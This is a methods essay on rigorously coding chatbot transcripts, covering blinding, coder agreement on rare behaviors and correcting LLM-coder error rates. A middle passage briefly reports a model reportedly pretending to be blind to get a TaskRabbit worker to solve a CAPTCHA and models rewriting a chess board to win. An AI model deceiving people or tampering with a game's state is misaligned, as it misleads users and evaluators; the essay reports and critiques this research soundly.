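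Conversation analysts defend writing categories after reading the transcript most strongly. Clift and Mandelbaum (2024), in *Discovering a Candidate Phenomenon*, describe a tradition of "unmotivated looking", in which the researcher starts from the recording rather than a question. They advise using plain words at first, because a technical term can limit what the researcher sees. Clift once noticed a woman's hand, holding a pen, drop to the table just after her daughter gave an insolent reply. She did not know what the gesture was, but she watched for similar ones and found the same woman dropping her arm after other unhelpful replies. It turned out to be a visible display of exasperation, which a list of gestures drawn up in advance might never have included.

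Clift then looked for more cases in a recording of a family dinner at which a teenager makes one futile appeal after another, and she found them. She chose the recording because it was likely to contain the behavior, which makes it excellent for collecting examples and understanding what the behavior does, but poor for estimating how common it is. The same is true of "AI psychosis" transcripts that researchers seek out after reading the first one.

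Gelman and Loken also defend exploration, saying they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time. The sensible course is to let the first transcript suggest the codes and then test them on other text.

### Testing the codes on other text

The first step is to freeze the codebook. The analyst saves a dated version with the definitions, examples, cut-offs and the LLM coder's prompt, and changes nothing during the final count. If a definition has to change, the analyst recodes everything. Freezing prevents the analyst from adjusting the codes in response to the results, but the codes are still fitted to the text that inspired them.

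Egami and colleagues recommend dividing the documents at the start, developing the codebook on one part and estimating results only on the other. They show that using the same documents for both can lead even a well-intentioned analyst to mistake noise for a real effect. In a study like that of Moore and colleagues, it is natural to divide the material by participant. The analyst could, for example, write the codes from ten people's logs and report the rates for the other nine, but the codes would miss anything that appears only in those nine.

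When there is only one conversation, writing the codes from the first half and counting in the second is a weak test, because the earlier messages shape the later ones. If the user and the chatbot have been calling their project "the lattice" for a week, they will probably keep doing so, and a code built around that word will keep fitting. The user, the model and usually the topic also stay the same. A good fit in the second half is useful evidence that the codes still describe this conversation later on, but it doesn't show that they would fit another one.

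A code's failure in the second half is also hard to interpret. The code may become rarer because the analyst fitted it too closely to the first half, or because the user changed the subject. The analyst often knows how the conversation ends before writing any codes, especially if newspapers have covered it. Assigning messages to the two parts at random is worse than splitting the conversation into halves, because nearly every message set aside will have close neighbors in the part the analyst read.

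A new conversation is a much better test, with the same user or with others depending on the claim. The analyst should select it by a rule that ignores whether it looks like the first, and the coders should not know which result the analyst expects. Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment, then repeated the study on a new sample with a fixed plan. The team estimated that the repeat had more than a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but the result was not significant (p = 0.59). Findings from chatbot conversations can also fail to replicate. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026), only 28.6% of the findings that had passed the stricter statistical screen replicated in held-out data.

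*DelusionEval* (2026) uses 16 of the codes from Moore and colleagues to score replies by newer chatbots, and finds that these chatbots still show behaviors typical of delusional spirals. Nobody could have fitted the codes to these replies, because the replies did not exist when the codes were written. But the chatbots were continuing 589 different conversation histories from 18 users who had reported such spirals, so the results show how the models respond once a spiral is under way. Their replies in ordinary conversations could be quite different.

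*Preregistration* means depositing a dated copy of the codes and planned analysis before seeing the data. Gelman and Loken call this "close to meaningless" for data the researchers already know well, and that applies to any transcript the analyst has read. It works much better for text that nobody on the team has seen. In a lawsuit, for instance, an expert could register the codes, the denominator and the comparison before the company hands over the logs. Baumann and colleagues recommend also registering the choice of model and prompt, and afterwards reporting every combination tried.

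Reporting everything is also the one remedy left when the analyst has already read the only transcript. Someone who tried 20 codes should list all 20 with their results. Readers can then apply a stricter standard, such as requiring each test to pass at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%. The analyst can likewise run all 54 analyses of praise and show the spread of results. If praise is more common in the later part of the conversation in 50 of them, the choice of analysis hardly matters. If it is more common in only 20, the analyst should not present one of those 20 as the finding.

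## Coders who know what result is expected

Some messages remain ambiguous even with a frozen codebook. Suppose a chatbot writes, "That's an unusual approach, and few people would have thought of it." One coder may read this as praise and another as tactful doubt. A coder who knows that the study is about flattery, or that the user ended up in hospital, is more likely to see praise. Researchers call this *expectation bias*. Even honest coders can show this bias if they resolve doubtful cases in the way that fits the expected result. *Blinding* means withholding facts that could sway coders, such as the hypothesis or the outcome.

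A coder's expectations can produce a finding by changing how a few ambiguous cases are coded. Suppose an analyst compares the first 1,000 replies in a conversation with the last 1,000. In each set, 300 replies clearly contain praise, 600 clearly don't, and 100 are ambiguous. A coder with no expectation marks 50 of the ambiguous replies in each set as praise, so the rate is 35% both times. A coder who has heard that the chatbot grew more flattering marks 25 in the early set and 75 in the late one. The rates become 32.5% and 37.5%, and a standard test for two proportions gives p ≈ 0.02. The two coders may disagree on as few as 50 of the 2,000 replies, or 2.5%, so their measured agreement would be excellent. If both coders had expected an increase, they might agree even more closely while both reporting an increase that didn't happen.

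### Experiments with human observers

In an experiment from the 1960s, Cordaro and Ison asked students to count how often flatworms moved and turned. They told some students to expect active worms and others sluggish ones, although they had assigned the worms at random. Students who expected activity counted 18 movements and 49 turns on average, while the others counted one movement and 10 turns. In *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, van Wilgenburg and Elgar (2013) retell the experiment and caution that the students had little or no training. Even so, it shows that an observer's expectations can bias even counts of specific events.

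Van Wilgenburg and Elgar looked for the same effect among professionals in 79 published experiments on how ants treat nestmates (members of their own colony) and strangers. Biologists expect little or no aggression between nestmates. Signs of aggression are quick and easy to confuse, since an ant may open its jaws to threaten another ant or to ask it for food. Only 23 of the experiments were explicitly blind, with observers who did not know which colony the ants came from. Among the experiments with usable information, aggression between nestmates appeared in 11 of the 15 blind ones but only nine of the 42 others. The measured difference between nestmates and strangers was also half as large in the blind experiments (1.38 standard deviations, compared with 2.76). This is weaker evidence than the flatworm experiment, because teams that blind their observers may also differ in other ways, such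 as the species they study or the care they take.

A much larger experiment found no effect of expectation. Uhlmann, Yochum and Ampe (2020), in *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, had 436 people, most of them veterinary students, score the reflexes of fish in short clips. They showed some clips twice, once labeled with the true time the fish had spent out of water and once with 15 or 30 minutes added. They mirrored or brightened the copies so that raters would not recognize them. Raters who expected time out of water to weaken the reflexes did not give the same fish lower scores when the label showed the longer time.

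The result may differ from the flatworm result because Uhlmann and colleagues trained their raters on example clips and gave them a concrete description of each score, such as whether the tail flexed beyond the hand. Their false information was also weaker, since raters saw a number of minutes and had to work out what it implied, whereas Cordaro and Ison's students were told outright what the worms would do.

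In medical trials, too, the effect depends on how much judgment a measurement requires. A 2016 review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, reports that assessors who knew which treatment patients had received made odds ratios for subjective yes-or-no outcomes look about 36% more favorable, with a wide uncertainty range of 4% to 57%. The effect was negligible where studies combined objective and subjective outcomes. Many of these comparisons are between different trials, a weakness they share with the ant data. The best design has blind and non-blind assessors judge outcomes within the same trial. A 2023 meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pools three such studies and concludes with moderate certainty that non-blind assessors probably overestimate benefits.

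Van Wilgenburg and Elgar list four conditions that make observations prone to bias: the behavior lacks a clear definition, it is hard to perceive, scoring it takes subjective judgment, and the observer has an interest in the outcome. A written transcript largely removes the problem of perception, since coders can reread it as often as they like. The other three conditions depend on the code and the coder. Scoring "names a crisis line" takes little judgment, but scoring "manipulates the user" takes a great deal, and an expert witness who scores it also has an interest in the outcome because they work for a client.

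### Nim and his trainers

The closest precedent for studying striking chatbot transcripts is the attempt in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) retell this history as a warning to AI researchers. The people who raised the apes also interpreted their signs and wrote down the most impressive ones. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But an ape that often signs pairs of familiar words will sometimes produce a fitting pair by chance, and the researchers did not work out how often to expect this.

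Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild relatives in Africa. He set out to document every interaction between Nim and the trainers and to count the signs. After many hours of watching the videos, he concluded that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs that suited the situation. Nim's famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of requests such as "give orange me give eat orange", with no grammar. Nim could have learned just that more signing brought the orange sooner. Terrace published the negative results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

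Expectation affected both what the handlers wrote down and what the apes did. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes experiments from the 1960s in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal demonstrated the second effect in rats. Students who believed their laboratory rats came from a "bright" strain got better performance from them than students with supposedly "dull" rats, although all the rats came from one colony.

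Someone who codes a finished transcript can't change what the chatbot wrote, but the user may have prompted it, as Nim's trainers prompted Nim. A user who asks "Are you waking up?" gives the chatbot a strong cue, and a reader who sees only the reply will miss it. Terrace could find the prompting because his recordings included the trainers. For the same reason, an analyst should keep the user's messages in the file even when coding only the chatbot's replies.

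Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, was repeating these mistakes in 2025. One of their examples is a widely told story about OpenAI's GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

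Summerfield and colleagues also criticize a study of models that cheat at chess, because its definition of a "hack" covered moves that were merely unexpected. The study included these moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. But a model that plays badly would also fit this definition, so ambiguous cases count as hacks, which is the expected result. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%.

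Someone worried about catastrophic risks could reply that one example is enough to reveal a danger. Summerfield and colleagues agree that examples are useful for this, but compare a single example to one bad call in tennis. A player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which. This is a good answer to claims about a tendency, but a weaker one to claims that something happened once, as with ChatGPT's false assurance to Brooks.

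Their paper has a related weakness, because it illustrates each fault with selected studies and doesn't count how many studies share it. It therefore shows that these faults occur but not how typical they are. The paper does not argue that AI scheming is impossible or unlikely.

### What an LLM coder is told

An LLM coder has no career or client to protect, but an analyst can still lead it to expect a particular result. The prompt has to define the code, such as what counts as praise, but analysts often add more than that. In the instruction "This conversation led to a psychotic episode. Find the messages in which the chatbot reinforced the user's delusions," the analyst reveals the outcome, assumes that the user had delusions, and asks only for messages that reinforced them. A more neutral prompt would define several codes, including some for disagreement and caution, and ask which fit.

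The effect of a loaded prompt on the labels will depend on the model and the code. Baumann and colleagues' experiments with reworded prompts suggest that the shift can matter, and an analyst can measure it by copying the fish experiment's design. The analyst gives the model the same 300 messages three times, once with the definitions alone, once with a note that the user was later hospitalized, and once with a note that the user was a novelist trying out a plot. If the model marks 30% of messages in the neutral run and 38% after the hospital note, the note probably accounts for most of the difference. Repeating the neutral run shows how much the labels vary by chance. This test needs disguised copies and many raters when the coders are people, but not when the coder is a model and each run starts afresh, because nothing carries over from earlier runs.

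A model may also have information that the analyst did not give it. If its training data included news coverage of a case like Brooks's, it could link the conversation to the reported outcome. Removing names helps, though distinctive phrases may still identify the case.

Expectations can also influence the result before coding starts. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) gave a model the codebook and had it extract the excerpts likely to fit the codes. Two LLM coders then labeled only those excerpts. This collects examples efficiently, but it would distort a rate because the model has already removed much of the text in which the behavior is absent. The coders could also answer "undecidable", an option worth copying. An analyst who allows this answer can report the doubtful messages separately and show how the rate changes if all or none of them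 count.

### Judgments that carry over

A coder who labels a conversation in order also forms expectations from their own earlier labels. Schessl used an LLM coder to mark manipulative replies and two other behaviors. The model first read the whole conversation, with instructions to identify its turning points and phases of escalation or de-escalation. It then labeled the messages in batches of 30, with a summary of the conversation and its own previous five rows of labels in view. A model that has just described a phase of escalation may well find manipulation there, and positive labels in the previous rows can make another positive label more likely.

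Schessl acknowledges that this shared context may partly explain why labels of the same kind tend to follow one another. He checked whether labels changed more often at the boundaries between recorded sections of his files, as they might if the coder started fresh with each section. Changes in the manipulation label were slightly more common there, but changes in the other two were rarer. These sections may not match the batches that the model saw, so the check can't separate carry-over from real persistence.

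Carry-over from one label to the next can create apparent "episodes" of manipulation. Suppose a coder who judges each reply alone would mark 20% of them, scattered at random. When the coder can see the previous label, the chance of a mark rises to 40% after a marked reply and falls to 15% after an unmarked one. The overall rate stays at 20%, because 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 15% = 20%, but marked replies now follow each other twice as often. If the chance instead stays at 20% after an unmarked reply and rises to 40% only after a marked one, the overall rate rises to 25%.

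Showing the coder earlier messages without their labels, as Moore and colleagues did, reduces this problem because the coder's earlier labeling mistakes don't affect its later labels. The earlier messages themselves can still influence its judgment.

### The same code with four models

The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, studied a GPT-4o chatbot that guided people through four days of reflection on their careers. In the main study, the chatbot had instructions to ask "gently challenging" questions. To find out whether it did, the researchers tested four models as coders against two people who had each labeled the same 100 chatbot turns. The answer key included only the turns on which both people agreed. The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

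| Coder | "Challenge" | "Validation" (praise, approval or reassurance) |
|---|---|---|
| The two people, with each other | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the answer key | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.5, with the answer key | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Gemini Flash, with the answer key | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, with the answer key | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Any of the four would have been adequate for validation, but the choice matters a great deal for challenge. The code requires the doubt to come from the chatbot. If a user voices a worry and the chatbot asks to hear more, that is only a follow-up question, so a coder has to work out who raised the doubt. Challenges were also so rare that the test can only have included a few, and a handful of labels could have changed any of these scores considerably.

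Nepal and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 for this code and found that the chatbot challenged people in 1.2% of its turns. They do not give the rates that the other models would have produced. A model that caught every real challenge but also wrongly marked 5% of the other turns as challenges would have produced a rate of about 6%, which is still low but five times as high.

The researchers sensibly set a rule for choosing models before they saw any scores. For each code, they would use a model whose agreement with the answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people. But the people agreed so poorly on challenge that the threshold was only 0.29, and both Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 met it. Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly the better choice, but the rule allowed either. For a difficult code, a study should run at least two of the qualifying models on the full transcript and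 report each model's rate.

Agreement between models doesn't rule out expectation bias, since two models given the same leading prompt may make the same mistakes. Their disagreements are still informative. Kim and Mitchell had LLM coders debate the excerpts they disagreed on, and accuracy was higher where the debates were intense and remained unresolved. An analyst should therefore record disagreements instead of pressing the coders to agree.

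### Blinding a transcript

Researchers who study animals have simple ways to keep observers blind. In *Development and Validation of a Test for the Classification of Horses*, an author who did no scoring gave the videos random numbers, and four observers scored them without knowing which horses were already trained. In *Qualitative behavioral assessment of dogs with acute pain*, the researchers hid the hypothesis by telling observers that the study tested a method for describing dog behavior, without mentioning pain.

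Both ideas work for chatbot transcripts:

1. Someone who will not code prepares the file. This person removes names, dates, the model's version and any mention of the outcome, and gives each message a random number.
2. The same person shuffles the messages, each with the same small number of preceding messages attached. Coders then can't easily tell early replies from late ones.
3. Messages from ordinary conversations with the same model go into the pile, so that coders don't know whether a given message comes from the suspect transcript.
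4. The coders are people who did not write the codebook and have not followed the case. Their list of codes includes behaviors that would count against the hypothesis.
5. An LLM coder gets each message in a new session, without a summary or earlier labels.

The analyst can test whether the source of each message is hidden by asking the coders to guess it. If half the messages come from the suspect transcript, guessing alone gives about 50% correct, and over 200 messages it will rarely exceed 57%. A score of 90% means the coders could identify the source from the text. This will sometimes happen, because a reply about "the lattice" is easy to distinguish from help with a recipe. Replacing distinctive words with neutral ones hides the source better, but it alters the evidence and can make a grandiose message look ordinary.

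People who check an LLM coder's labels should also be blind to them. In Moore and colleagues' study, two team members reviewed the 81 messages that the model had marked as being about suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69. Reviewers who know that every message carries the label may accept doubtful ones. Randomly mixing in 81 similar but unmarked messages would show how readily reviewers apply the label.

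The main drawback of blinding is lost context. "Yes, I'd do it tonight" may encourage a user to send an email or to stop taking medication, and only the preceding message shows which. Two or three earlier messages are enough for many codes, but not for "contradicts what it said last week" or "breaks a promise". For these, the coder can read everything up to the message in question and nothing after it. The coder then doesn't know how the conversation ended, but can still see where it was heading. In a conversation of 1,000 messages, coding every message this way requires about 500,000 message readings, compared with about 4,000 when the coder sees three preceding messages. An LLM coder can do this, but human coders will have to work with a sample.

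Another option is to code the same messages twice, first with little context and then with more. If the share coded as harmful encouragement rises from 10% to 18%, the added context clearly affected the coding. The comparison can't show whether the context helped coders understand the messages or biased them toward seeing harm, so someone has to read the messages whose labels changed.

Sometimes blinding is impossible, for instance when the only available coder has already read the whole transcript. *EthoCRED*, a set of reporting standards for studies of how chemicals affect animal behavior, recommends blinding but doesn't treat every unblinded study as unreliable. *Acute Submaximal Running Potentiates the Straub Tail Response to Meperidine*, a study of mice, is a good example of disclosure. It reports that one observer scored every animal while knowing its treatment, and points out that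 its main null results went against the hypothesis, so expectation is unlikely to explain them.

An analyst of a transcript can make the same argument. Nepal and colleagues expected the career conversations to leave people less decided, and designed their measure of certainty partly to detect this. Instead, average certainty on a five-point scale rose from 4.11 in people's first messages of a session to 4.32 in their last.

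## Coder agreement and errors when a behavior is rare

Coders who don't know the hypothesis or the outcome still make mistakes. Researchers usually check for these by having two coders label the same messages independently and counting how often they agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide when a behavior is rare. Two coders who each mark a random 5% of messages, without reading them, will agree on about 90% because both leave most messages unmarked.

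*Kappa*, the measure of agreement that Nepal and colleagues used, adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of messages on which the coders would agree if each marked as many messages as they actually did but chose them at random. In each of the two invented cases below, the coders label 200 messages and disagree on 20.

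| | Common behavior | Rare behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark the message | 80 | 5 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 100 | 175 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50.5% | 86.1% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.28 |

In the first case, each coder marks 90 messages, or 45%, so expected agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.80. In the second case, each coder marks 15 messages, or 7.5%, so expected agreement rises to 0.075² + 0.925² ≈ 0.861 and kappa falls to about 0.28.

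The low kappa reflects a real problem, not just a quirk of the formula. In the second case, both coders marked only five of the 25 messages that at least one of them marked. Both would report a rate of 7.5%, but mostly from different messages. Still, kappas for common and rare codes aren't directly comparable, so a study should report the four counts as well.

In the study by Moore and colleagues, three people labeled 20 messages for each code, and for two of the codes they were unanimous on 16 of the 20. Kappa was 0.68 for the user reporting a mental health diagnosis, but −0.07 for the chatbot dismissing counterevidence. For dismissing counterevidence, all 16 unanimous labels were "no", and in each of the other four messages only one coder saw a dismissal.

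Two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong, even without shared expectations. Suppose 20 of 200 replies truly praise the user and another 40 only open with a stock phrase such as "Great question." If the codebook excludes such phrases but both coders count them, they will mark the same 60 replies. Kappa is then 1, and the reported rate is 30% instead of 10%.

Running an LLM coder several times has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers ten times each under three prompts. On the part of the test where about half the answers were right, ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model that misreads an item tends to misread it again, so a majority vote removes little of the error.

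### How false alarms swamp a rare behavior

To measure accuracy, an analyst has to compare the coder's labels with more trustworthy ones, usually from careful human coding. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases the coder marks, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unmarked. *Precision* is the share of marked messages that are true cases.

Suppose a behavior has a *prevalence* of 2%, meaning that it truly occurs in 20 of 1,000 messages. A coder with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 18 of the 20, but also marks 5% of the other 980:

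| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Unmarked | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The raw rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and precision is only 27%. Overall accuracy is still 95%, but a coder that never marked anything would be 98% accurate.

False alarms matter more as the behavior gets rarer. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest uses to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a coder that wrongly marks one non-case in 1,000 will produce about as many false alarms as correct marks. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to prevent false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

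Better models reduce the problem. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), a study supported by OpenAI, compared GPT's labels with human ones on more than 1,000 tasks and found GPT "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators". But a coder as good as a person may still raise too many false alarms when a code is rare. For 90% of the marks in the example to be correct, the coder could raise only two false alarms in 980 messages, a specificity of 99.8%. Asirvatham and colleagues also warn that noisy labels can bias estimates unless researchers correct them with validation data.

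### Correcting a rate for known errors

An analyst who knows the coder's error rates can work backward to the true prevalence. Let π be the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity, *Sp* the specificity and *m* the share of messages marked. The marks consist of true cases caught and false alarms:

*m* = *Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for labels from an LLM. In the example, the correction gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 2%, the true figure.

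The correction lowers the rates of rare behaviors but raises those of common ones, because misses outnumber false alarms when most messages are true cases. With these error rates, misses and false alarms are equal in number when one third of messages are true cases. If Adler's classifier for unwavering agreement had the same error rates, his 85% would become (0.85 − 0.05)/0.85 ≈ 94%.

The formula can also give an impossible negative estimate, for example when the coder marks 4% of messages but false alarms alone should account for nearly 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. With a single transcript, a negative estimate may also mean that the coder's specificity is better on that transcript than the analyst assumed.

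The opposite mistake, overestimating specificity, is more dangerous. Suppose the coder's specificity was 95% in an earlier study but is 93% in this transcript. The coder marks about 87 of the 1,000 messages, or 8.7%, and correcting with the earlier figure gives (0.0866 − 0.05)/0.85 ≈ 4.3%, more than twice the true rate.

One user's style can easily cause such a difference. Some people say "this job is killing me" every few days, and a coder that takes the phrase for a suicidal thought will make that mistake every time. In a test set drawn from hundreds of users, one person's favorite phrase hardly matters, but in that person's own transcript it could cause most of the false alarms. A longer transcript doesn't cancel the error because the phrase keeps coming back. With 10,000 messages instead of 1,000, the corrected estimate would still center on the same wrong value, 4.3%, but the usual 95%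 interval would narrow to about 3.7% to 5.0%, which would make the analyst more confident in it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a mistake in borrowed error rates changes the estimate in proportion to 1/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1). In the example, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is 0.85, so a two-point mistake in specificity adds 2.3 points to the estimate. With a weak coder for whom it is 0.3, the same mistake would add 6.5 points.

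Error rates can vary widely even within one task. When Fiedler had an LLM grade two models' answers to biology questions, the divisor was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Using one model's error rates for both could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. An analyst who compares two users with one set of error rates runs the same risk.

### How Moore and colleagues checked their LLM coder

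Moore and colleagues tested their LLM coder on 560 messages, 20 for each of the 28 codes. For each code they took ten messages that the LLM had marked and ten at random. Three of seven team members labeled each message without seeing the LLM's labels. Kappa was 0.613 among the humans and 0.566 between the LLM and the human majority. The LLM matched the majority on 77.9% of the messages.

The first kappa shows that people who knew the codebook well applied it fairly consistently. The other two figures are harder to interpret because half of the test messages were preselected. The halves gave very different results:

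| | Preselected half | Random half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 280 | 280 | 560 |
| Marked by the LLM | 250 | 49 | 299 |
| Marked by the human majority | 166 | 25 | 191 |
| Marked by both | 164 | 19 | 183 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 76% | 96% |
| Precision | 66% | 39% | 61% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 87% | 78% |

(The LLM's marks in the preselected half fall short of 280, presumably because the team raised some cut-offs after choosing the messages.)

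The overall sensitivity of 96% is much too high, because messages that the LLM has already marked include almost none of the cases it missed. The 76% from the random half is the better estimate, though it is based on only 25 cases. In that half, the LLM marked almost twice as many messages as the humans did. Its accuracy there was 87%, lower than the 91% a coder would have scored by marking nothing.

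Errors were much more common for some codes than for others. If the LLM missed no cases of a behavior, the true rate is the marked rate multiplied by precision. The last column below applies this to five codes for the chatbot's messages:

| Code | Marked in the test | Confirmed by human majority | Rate in the logs | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies sentience | 14 | 13 | 21.2% | 20% |
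| Praises or encourages the user | 18 | 15 | 65.0% | 54% |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 | 36.7% | 13% |
| Ascribes grand significance | 13 | 4 | 37.5% | 12% |
| Restates what the user said | 9 | 3 | 36.3% | 12% |

The first two rates are well supported, but the last three may be about three times too high. The test is small, so the result for grand significance, four out of 13, is compatible with a precision anywhere from 13% to 58%. Even 58% precision would lower the rate from 37.5% to about 22%.

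However, the human majority is not always right. For the grand significance code, the three humans never agreed unanimously on a "yes", and their kappa was only 0.17. When the team reviewed one reply that the LLM but none of the three humans had marked as a restatement, they thought the LLM might have been correct. The problem with this code may lie as much in its definition as in the LLM.

On the code for the chatbot dismissing counterevidence, the LLM and the human majority agreed on all 20 messages because neither marked any of them. This agreement doesn't show whether the LLM was right about the 6,145 messages it marked with this code in the full logs. Moore and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

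Two team members checked every message marked for two sensitive codes. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages marked for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 marked for violent thoughts (62%). The LLM had scored eight out of ten on both codes in the smaller test, which shows that ten messages are too few to estimate precision well.

The full review removed the false alarms but could not find the cases that the LLM had missed. Moore and colleagues point out that people may use euphemisms for suicide, and the strict cut-off of nine makes misses more likely. By the earlier estimate, users wrote about 181,000 messages. If the LLM overlooked a suicidal thought in one of every 2,000, it missed about 90, more than the 69 it found. Even if the team read 3,000 unmarked messages at random and found no suicidal thoughts, as many as one in 1,000 of the rest could still contain one, or about 180 missed messages.

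*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used an LLM coder to mark posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners, and had human coders check both marked and unmarked posts. The human coders confirmed 463 of 600 marked posts and found six missed disclosures among 361 unmarked ones. The paper reports 6/361, or 1.7%, as the false negative rate. But that term normally means the share of true cases that a coder misses, whereas 1.7% is the share of unmarked posts that were true cases. If the LLM coder had marked 500 of 10,000 posts and the same percentages held, it would have caught about 386 disclosures and missed about 158, a false negative rate of 29%.

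### Hand-coding a random sample of the transcript

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs to label data and found that many recommend it without rigorous validation. Only four mention that labeling errors could affect a study's statistical conclusions. For a single transcript, the best protection is to have people code a random sample of its messages, because the error rates in that sample reflect how this user and chatbot write.

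The sample should not include messages that the analyst used to improve the prompt, because the LLM will probably do unusually well on those. In *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data*, Na and Feng (2025) hand-coded a random 30% of the utterances in student discussions to tune their method and another 10% to test it.

The simplest way to combine the two sets of labels is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI). The analyst calculates the LLM's rate minus the human coders' rate in the random sample, then subtracts that difference from the LLM's rate for the whole transcript. Suppose an LLM marks 30% of a chatbot's 2,000 replies as praise. In a random sample of 200 replies, the LLM marks 64 and the human coders mark 48. They agree on 44 of these. The LLM's rate in the sample is eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 8% = 22%, give or take 4.4 points. The human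 labels alone would give 24%, give or take 5.6 points.

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 21% with the same sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the hand-coded messages have a different prevalence from the rest, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This helps when the hand-coded messages come from elsewhere. But a random sample from the transcript itself has the right prevalence on average, and PPI doesn't require the error rates to be the same for every kind of message, so PPI is usually the better choice for a single transcript.

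PPI works badly for rare behaviors, though. In the earlier example with 2% prevalence, the LLM's false alarms add so much noise that PPI's margin of error is almost 60% wider than with human labels alone. A refinement, PPI++, gives the LLM's labels less weight when they are less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.27, which makes the margin only 12% narrower than with human labels alone.

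For a rare behavior, it is better to use the LLM's marks to choose which messages people read. In the same example, people could read all 67 marked messages and a random 300 of the 933 unmarked ones. They would confirm 18 cases among the marked messages. If they found none among the 300, eight or more missed cases would be unlikely, so the true total would probably be between 18 and 25, or 1.8% to 2.5%. An estimate from a random sample of 367 messages would have a margin of error of more than one percentage point on either side.

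Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version of this idea. They sample items with high risk scores more often, then weight each item to correct for the uneven sampling. To search for missed suicidal thoughts, a team could read half of the messages that the LLM scored from four to eight and 1% of those it scored lower. Each case in the first group would count as two and each case in the second as 100. A single case in the second group would change the total a lot, but the estimate would reflect that uncertainty.

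*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) extends the correction to questions beyond the overall rate, such as whether a behavior is more common in some parts of the transcript. The LLM labels every message, and experts then code a sample in which each message had a known chance of selection. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts repurposed for deception, used DSL with a random 10% of accounts coded by hand.

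DSL replaces the label of each hand-coded message with

prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection.

Suppose the LLM gives a message a 0.3 probability of containing praise. The message had a 10% chance of being selected for a human check, and the person who checked it found praise. Its new value is 0.3 + (1 − 0.3)/0.1 = 7.3. The value is too large to be a sensible label for one message because it also represents nine others that nobody checked, but the errors cancel on average. The analyst then uses these values in place of the labels.

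All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a "prevalence effect" that makes people miss cases more often when they are rare. To counter it, the paper suggests adjusting how many positive examples coders see in the feedback on their work. It also suggests asking coders for probabilities instead of a yes or no, then recalibrating the answers.

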